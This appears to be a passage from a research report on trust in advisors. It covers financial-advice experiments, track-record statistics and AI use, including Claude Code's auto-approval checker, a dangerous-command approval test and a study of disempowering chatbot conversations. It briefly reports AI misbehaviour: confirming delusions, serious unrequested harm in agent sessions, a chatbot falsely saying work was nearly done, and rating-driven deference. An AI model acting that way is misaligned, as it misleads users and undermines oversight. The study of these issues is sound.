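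In one experiment, 1,274 Australian adults watched videos of the same two actors playing financial advisors on four topics. On each topic, one advisor gave correct advice and the other gave incorrect advice, and participants chose whose advice they would follow. Earlier testing had shown that two topics were easy (paying off credit card debt and combining retirement accounts) and two were hard (diversifying shares and choosing an index fund with low fees). Each correct choice earned an entry in a draw for A$50, but participants did not learn the right answers until the end of the survey.

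One type of advisor gave good advice on an easy topic, bad advice on both hard topics and good advice on the other easy one. Participants tended to rate this advisor as just as trustworthy, competent and professional as one who had been right about everything. Another type gave bad advice on the easy topics and good advice on the hard ones. This second type was also right half the time, but only advisors who were wrong about everything were rated less trustworthy.

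That comparison mixes two effects, because the advisors differed both in how they started and in which topics they got wrong. Other sequences separate these effects by comparing advisors who were right about the first two topics and wrong about the last two with advisors who did the reverse. Both types got one easy and one hard topic right, yet participants rated those who started well more highly. *First Impressions Matter*, the version published in 2018, adds that people more often followed advisors who gave good advice before bad.

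A bad start may affect trust more than a good one. Susan Thorp, one of the researchers, said in UNSW BusinessThink's *Financial advice* that people were much less likely to trust later recommendations from advisors who had given bad advice on straightforward matters. Good advice on such matters increased later trust only "to some extent", she said.

In a follow-up experiment on how a good first impression survives bad advice, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018, *Learning and Confirmation Bias*) showed similar videos to 2,003 people and compared two ways clients might learn about an advisor. Both start from the assumption that a good advisor gives good advice 75% of the time and a bad one 25% of the time. In both, clients who can tell whether the advice is good update their view of the advisor by ordinary probability theory. When they can't tell, a rational learner doesn't use the advice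 as evidence about the advisor, while a biased learner counts it as good if they already favour the advisor and as bad if they don't.

Suppose a client starts out undecided and the advisor gives good advice on an easy topic. A rational client and a biased one would both raise their estimate of the chance that the advisor is good from 0.50 to 0.75. The advisor then gives unclear advice on two hard topics. The rational client stays at 0.75, but the biased one moves to 0.90 and then to 0.96. If the advisor had started with obviously bad advice, the same unclear advice would have taken the biased client from 0.25 down to 0.04. After reaching 0.96, the biased client would need to see three obvious mistakes to become undecided again, while the rational client at 0.75 would need to see one.

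Agnew and colleagues estimated that 63% of participants learned in the biased way. They inferred this from people's choices and from whether people said they would pay for another session, so the estimate depends on their model being roughly right. The model did predict better when it allowed for biased learners, including for 100 people whose data they had set aside. They also assumed the 75% figure, but the results were much the same with 60%.

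It is reasonable to follow an advisor with a better record when you can't judge the advice yourself. But it is a mistake to count that advice afterwards as further evidence that the advisor is good. A small difference in first impressions can then grow without the advisor getting anything else right. Other signals also mattered more on hard topics. Participants favored an advisor with a professional certificate over one without it by 5 percentage points on hard topics and 2.6 on easy ones.

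These experiments varied how hard the topics were, but not the reward for a correct choice. They show that trust carries over from questions people can judge to questions they can't. Consequential decisions are often hard to judge, because people make them rarely and may wait years for the result. But participants had little at stake, and might have looked more closely at the later advice if their own savings had depended on it.

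### Advisors who are usually better

An advisor can earn trust on small matters and then cause a large loss, even without hidden motives. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five experiments with 1,351 people. Participants chose repeatedly between lotteries whose odds they did not know, with advice from a human and an algorithm. The human advice came from earlier players, who tended to favour the option that was usually better, even when it was worse on average. Some algorithms recommended the option with the best average result, and others the one that was usually better.

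Participants learned to prefer whichever advisor, human or algorithm, favoured the option that was usually better. This often reversed their initial preference for one source. The effect depended on how easily they could tell which advisor was better most of the time.

The danger is clear if an advisor recommends a gamble that gains 1 in 95% of rounds and loses 30 in the other 5%:

average result = (0.95 × 1) − (0.05 × 30) = −0.55

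A rival advisor recommends doing nothing, which always yields 0. This is better on average than the gambling advisor's advice, but worse in 95% of rounds. About 60% of people who follow the gambling advisor for ten rounds will see no loss, and to them the rival will seem to have been wrong every time. Even after 100 rounds, about a quarter of followers will still have made money overall.

Many people would choose the wrong advisor even if they reasoned well, because they have experienced too few losses. People also tend to underweight rare events when they learn about them from experience, which *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) describes as one of the most robust findings about such decisions. By contrast, prospect theory predicts that people overweight rare events when they read a description of the odds. Telling someone that advice carries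 a 5% chance of losing 30 might therefore protect them better than letting them try it for ten rounds.

Even a loss may not make people cautious for long, or at the right time. The same paper describes a "wavy" reaction to rare events: people's choices become less sensitive to the event for a few rounds after it happens, then more sensitive, peaking about 12 to 15 rounds later before the effect fades. Someone who has just suffered a rare loss may therefore briefly behave as if it were unlikely to happen again.

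An advisor who protects people against rare losses, by recommending insurance, backups or further medical tests, will usually seem to have wasted their money or time. If people choose advisors by how often the advice turned out better, they may drop the cautious one before the decision where caution would have helped.

### What a clean record proves

An advisor who has never been wrong may still have a substantial failure rate. One way to find the highest plausible rate is to ask how often an advisor could fail and still have a 5% chance of producing such a clean record by luck. For a failure rate f and a record of n rounds:

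(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

When the record is long, the answer is close to 3 divided by the number of rounds.

| Rounds without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 300 successes, the failure rate could still be about 1%. The judge with the Beta(2,2) prior would similarly estimate it at 2/304, or about 0.7%.

Whether a 1% failure rate is low enough depends on how much a failure costs. Suppose following an advisor without checking saves $50 worth of effort each time. If a mistake costs $100, the advisor could be wrong almost half the time before checking became worthwhile. If a mistake costs $100,000, the failure rate has to be below 1 in 2,000, and establishing that would take about 6,000 rounds without a failure. At ten questions a day, 300 successes would take a month to collect, and 6,000 would take about 20 months.

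This calculation also assumes that the person would have noticed any failure. If people notice only one failure in ten, 300 rounds without a noticed failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 10%. In the experiments on financial advice, people often missed bad advice on the topics where they most needed help.

The old questions must also resemble the new one. A record of 300 correct answers about recipes and train times is weak evidence of how often the same advisor is wrong about tumours. Even a record on the same subject may consist mostly of routine cases, while people tend to worry most about unusual ones. If an advisor is right 99.9% of the time on routine questions and 80% of the time on unusual ones, 300 routine questions will probably produce no errors. That record would suggest a failure rate of at most 1%, even though the advisor is wrong on 20% of unusual questions.

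The kind of enemy Sobel described is always honest on small matters and always lies on large ones, so 3,000 honest answers about small matters are no more informative than 30. To learn about motives, the follower needs to see how the advisor behaves when the advisor would gain from lying, or find out who benefits from the advice.

Lukyanov and Vlasova cite work by Schottmüller in which clients may dismiss a very competent advisor with a spotless record because they infer that the advice was biased or uninformative. An advisor who recommends only safe options will rarely fail visibly, and occasional failures can be a sign that the advisor takes worthwhile risks.

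### Do high stakes make people more cautious?

When more is at stake, people have more reason to check advice, but not necessarily to give it less weight. The formula for the best weight on advice contains only the errors of the judge and the advisor. A judge's own guess does not become more accurate because more depends on it. Someone who has to choose between two treatments and knows less than the doctor does not become safer by ignoring the doctor. A second opinion might help, and the higher the stakes, the more it is worth paying for:

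value of a check = chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check catches it × loss avoided

If the advice has a 1% chance of being wrong and a second advisor would catch half of all errors, asking the second advisor is worth 50 cents when $100 is at stake and $500 when $100,000 is. This calculation leaves out the risk that the second advisor talks the person out of good advice.

High stakes do justify less reliance on an advisor in two situations. If the advisor might be an enemy, the chance of a lie rises with the stakes. And if the person can safely do nothing, a small chance of disaster from following the advice may outweigh a likely but modest benefit, though in many serious decisions doing nothing is also risky.

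The driving experiment described earlier hints that danger reduces reliance on automated machines, although the car also steered less steadily in the risky drive. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separates bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from decision-makers, who must choose whether to follow it. It reports a strong "human superiority effect" in decision-making, which suggests that people may become warier of AI when they have to act on its advice. But people who have to act may have little to lose, and those who prefer human advice might still follow an AI's if it were all they had.

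People act on AI advice about their own lives. Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, ran a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of the participants who discussed their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o in a single conversation of about 20 minutes, 75% later reported having followed its advice.

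This figure is weaker evidence of trust than it seems. People reported their own behaviour, and some may already have intended to do what the AI suggested. Health advice also ranges from going to bed earlier to refusing an operation, and people probably follow the easy suggestions more often. Even so, most of these participants acted on personal advice without first testing the AI on a series of smaller questions in the trial. Some may already have trusted AI from using it for other things, which would mean that trust carried over from one kind of question to another.

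## What does long-term use outside the laboratory show?

Most studies of AI-assisted decisions last a single session, according to de Jong's *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026). Outside the laboratory, people use the same assistant for months or years. Evidence about this long-term use comes mainly from usage records, interviews and surveys, which show how behaviour and opinions differ with experience. Apart from a few exceptions, such as the insulin-dosing data, these sources seldom include whether the advice was correct, so they rarely show whether people were right to trust it.

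### Letting a coding agent work alone

Some of the largest usage records come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, a conversational AI that writes software by editing files and running commands. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Approving an action resembles following advice, except that the AI, not the user, then carries it out.

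Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

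The two figures can rise together because people change how they supervise. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once they turn on automatic approval, they have to watch the work and interrupt when something goes wrong.

That change alone probably doesn't explain the whole increase in interruptions. The overall rate rose from 5% to 9% as automatic approval went from 20% to 40% of sessions. If sessions have similar numbers of turns and the interruption rates with and without automatic approval stayed fixed, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns with it and only 1% without it. A gap that wide seems unlikely. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks and have a better sense of when to intervene.

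Users can interrupt an AI for reasons other than distrust. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone.

People also let Claude Code work for longer, but only in the longest turns. In January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least 45 minutes, up from about 25 in October 2025. The typical turn still took about 45 seconds.

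### Is this growing trust?

Anthropic writes that the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but the rise could also occur because people who use automatic approval are more likely to stay with Claude Code. Those who give up early appear only among the new users. Suppose 100 people sign up, 20 who always use automatic approval and 80 who never do. If 16 of the 20 and 24 of the 80 stay long enough to reach 750 sessions, the share using automatic approval will have doubled from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour.

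The people at the far end of the curve are also unusually heavy users. The analysis covered users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day.

Skill could also explain part of the pattern. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* found that experienced Claude users attempt more valuable tasks and get successful responses more often. According to Axios' *America's next class war* (2026), people who had used Claude for at least six months had a 10% higher success rate, which their tasks, country and choice of model did not explain. People who have learned to give better instructions can reasonably rely on the results more. Here again, though, the less successful users may have stopped using Claude, which Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) lists as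 one of the report's three explanations.

People do not always hand over more work as they gain experience. The business blog The Business Engineer reports from the same data that long-term users were 8.7 percentage points less likely to give Claude a task to complete on its own. They more often worked through the task with Claude or used it to learn. These figures cover a different mix of work from the coding data, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

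Many people who reached 750 sessions were also using a better model by then than the one they started with, and may have been responding to the improvement. Anthropic argues that capability cannot fully explain the longer working times, because they grew smoothly instead of jumping whenever a new model came out. That argument concerns only the longest turns, so it does little to explain why people turned on automatic approval.

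Data from Anthropic's staff provide some evidence that greater autonomy was justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude judged whether each task had succeeded. Anthropic's staff may also be better than most customers at using the tool and spotting its mistakes.

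Software is also an unusually favourable case, because a programmer can find many errors quickly by running the code. Anthropic acknowledges that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

### When the default changes

People's settings are weaker evidence of their trust when the company chooses those settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans would no longer require the user's approval for each action. Instead, an automated checker reviews every action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to requiring the user's approval. In October, Anthropic said it would make this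 the default in most Claude apps.

Users could still choose another setting, and those who had already set their own default kept it unless they agreed to switch. But someone who now works in auto mode may never have chosen it, and they are relying on the checker as well as on Claude. A further rise in automatic approval after August would therefore be poor evidence of growing trust in Claude.

The usage data published with the change also cast doubt on how carefully users had been reviewing requests before they approved them manually. Users approved 97% of permission requests, although they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading. The figure alone doesn't prove this, because most requests concern routine commands that a careful person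 would also approve.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, whereas the automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more other requests.

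A long run of harmless requests gives people some reason to expect the next one to be harmless, so the decline could reflect misplaced trust. Boredom or tiredness would produce the same result. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because mistakes in the test environment could not damage their own projects.

Even so, people who approve each action by hand may supervise Claude little more than those who approve everything automatically. In that case, the increase from 20% to 40% exaggerates how much supervision people gave up, because many had probably stopped reading the approval requests before they turned them off.

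Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have preferred manual approval for riskier work.

### Deferring to a chatbot on personal matters

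Advice about relationships or health is harder to test than code. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out how often a conversation might leave someone "situationally disempowered". They define this as having inaccurate beliefs, making value judgments that are not authentically one's own, or acting against one's values.

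The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly valued or what they did afterwards, so they counted conversations with the potential to disempower the user, rather than confirmed cases. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 then rated this potential in the rest from "none" to "severe".

They counted deference separately, as "authority projection". In a mild case, a user might tell Claude "you're the expert on this", and in a severe one, promise to submit completely to its wisdom. The table gives the rates of severe cases from Anthropic's summary of the research.

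| What the researchers counted | Example of a severe case | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Potential for distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential for distorted value judgments | User leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential for distorted actions | User hands over many personal decisions | 1 in 6,000 |
| Dependency | User cannot get through the day without Claude | 1 in 2,500 |
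| Authority projection | User submits completely to Claude's judgment | 1 in 3,900 |

Mild potential for distortion was much more common, appearing in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each of the three types. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as harmful in itself. A patient who follows a doctor's advice may have accurate beliefs and be acting on their own values. Similarly, relying heavily on Claude does not prove that someone has been misled. The researchers did not check whether people who deferred to Claude would have made better decisions alone.

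The count of deference is also less reliable than the others. Severe authority projection was more common than moderate, at roughly 1 in 3,800 conversations compared with 1 in 8,500, whereas severe cases were the rarest for everything else the researchers measured. When they grouped the conversations by Claude's role, the second most common pattern was the reverse of deference, with the user as master and Claude as servant. Some of the conversations behind the 1 in 3,900 figure therefore did not involve deference to the AI.

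These are rates per conversation, not per person. If everyone faced the same risk, someone who had five conversations a day would have one with severe potential for distorted beliefs every eight or nine months. If a small group accounts for most of the cases, its members may have such conversations often, while most people never do. The researchers could not link one person's conversations together, so they could not tell these possibilities apart or test whether people came to defer to Claude because it had earlier given them good advice on smaller matters.

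Some users had acted on what Claude told them. In about 1 in 2,000 conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In about 1 in 5,600 conversations, the user had done something that seemed to conflict with their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, since many people with regrets would not return to tell the chatbot.

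### Do people rate such conversations badly?

In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than average. If users recognised the danger and disliked it, we would expect a smaller share. However, people who choose to rate a conversation may not be typical.

Users gave below-average ratings when they appeared to have acted against their values or adopted a moral judgment that was not their own. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers often identified these cases from expressions of regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Someone who never discovers that a belief is false has no reason to rate the conversation lower. Similarly, in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI's errors reduced its influence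 only after participants received feedback.

High ratings are therefore weak evidence that an advisor deserves trust. Training a model to produce conversations that users rate highly is also risky, because it may reward answers that encourage people to defer. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering answers much.

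In the rated sample, conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. People may have grown more willing to confide in Claude as they got used to it, or the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. Better models also make fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people complain about those, and other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the sample.

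### Why some people stay after errors

Interviews can reveal what people were thinking when they kept using an AI that had let them down. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore in 2025. Participants recorded video diaries, and the researchers interviewed them in their homes and offices for about two hours. Several of the researchers work for Google, which makes one of the chatbots.

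Many participants felt AI had made them more capable, and among those who did, even serious errors seldom changed how they used it. One business owner had asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. After repeated messages that the work was almost done, it failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it, partly because she believed AI had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult. A medical student who had received a made-up figure in investment advice said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

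Beacock and colleagues conclude that traditional models, in which good performance builds trust and errors reduce it, do not fully explain how people use conversational AI. The interviews support a more modest conclusion, that people may not use an AI less when they trust it less. Like users of automated aids, they may keep using it as before while their trust stays above a threshold, which is likely to be lower for those who value the AI's help more.

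The study may understate the damage errors do, because the researchers recruited people who used a chatbot every day, and anyone who had given up after a bad experience was unlikely to take part. It helps explain why some people keep using a chatbot despite its errors, but it can't be used to estimate how many stop.

It also relies on people's own accounts of what AI did for them. One woman credited AI with reversing her prediabetes, helping her leave her partner and getting an abusive manager fired. She had lost a parent, felt estranged from friends and family, and described the chatbot as her nutritionist, advisor and "big sister". Participants with unstable lives like hers tended to use AI for more sensitive matters and to report the largest gains. They may have had fewer people who could tell them when its advice was wrong. Beacock and colleagues accept that some of the reported gains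 may not be real.

People can keep using a chatbot without accepting every answer. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, mostly students, and 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. Those who trusted chatbots more did not report checking detectably less (correlation 0.01, plausible range −0.15 to 0.17). The survey measured each attitude with a single question and did not observe whether people checked, so it could have missed a weak relationship. Still, people who check an answer do not necessarily distrust the chatbot.

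### Asking the same questions over six months

Repeated surveys can show whether reported trust and use rise together. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months for *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*.

| Measure | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 36 | 23 |
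| Use AI daily | 52% | 64% | 96% |
| Perceived reliability (1 to 8) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Perceived data safety (1 to 8) | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.9 |

Daily use of AI rose sharply between the second and third surveys, while people's opinion of its reliability hardly changed. This fits the idea that people can rely on an advisor more without trusting it more. They also became less confident that AI systems kept their data safe, so one kind of trust can fall while use grows.

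These trends may not describe changes in individual people, because some participants left and others joined. The share of students rose from 43% to 61%. The groups were also very small. If we treat them as separate samples, the 0.8-point increase in perceived reliability between the first and third surveys has a margin of error of about 0.8 points.

Unlike most other studies of everyday use, this one compared confidence with accuracy. Participants attempted four math problems and could consult ChatGPT. About 95% got the easiest one right, but only 48% solved the hardest. On that problem, the share who believed ChatGPT's solution was correct was 35 percentage points higher than the share who answered correctly. Fewer participants thought they could prove the solution than believed it was correct.

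This suggests that people trusted ChatGPT too much on the hardest problem. However, only those who had used ChatGPT rated their confidence in its solution, while the accuracy figure covers everyone who submitted an answer, so some of the wrong answers may have come from people who worked alone.

### Several years with a planning system

*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), by Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, covers the longest experience with one advisor. Some of the logistics experts it studied had worked with an AI planning system since its introduction several years earlier. The system was a specialised tool, not a conversational AI. The paper reports that the experts came to trust it over time even though they could clearly describe its flaws.

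Frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted that trust. Each change made the system harder for the experts to understand and control, and a track record is a less reliable guide to a system that keeps changing. Claude Code's longest working times grew steadily as new models came out, with no sign of a similar disruption. But programmers can test a new model's work quickly, while a planner may need to see many plans carried out before knowing whether an update has helped.

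*The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* reports that the evidence on long-term use comes from interviews. People looking back over several years may misremember how much they trusted the system at the start, especially if it has since become part of their routine. Their accounts also cannot show how much trust the system's performance deserved.

The experts sometimes overrode the system's correct decisions to protect their colleagues' well-being, not because they thought the system had made a mistake. A record of how often they followed its advice would therefore have underestimated their trust in it.
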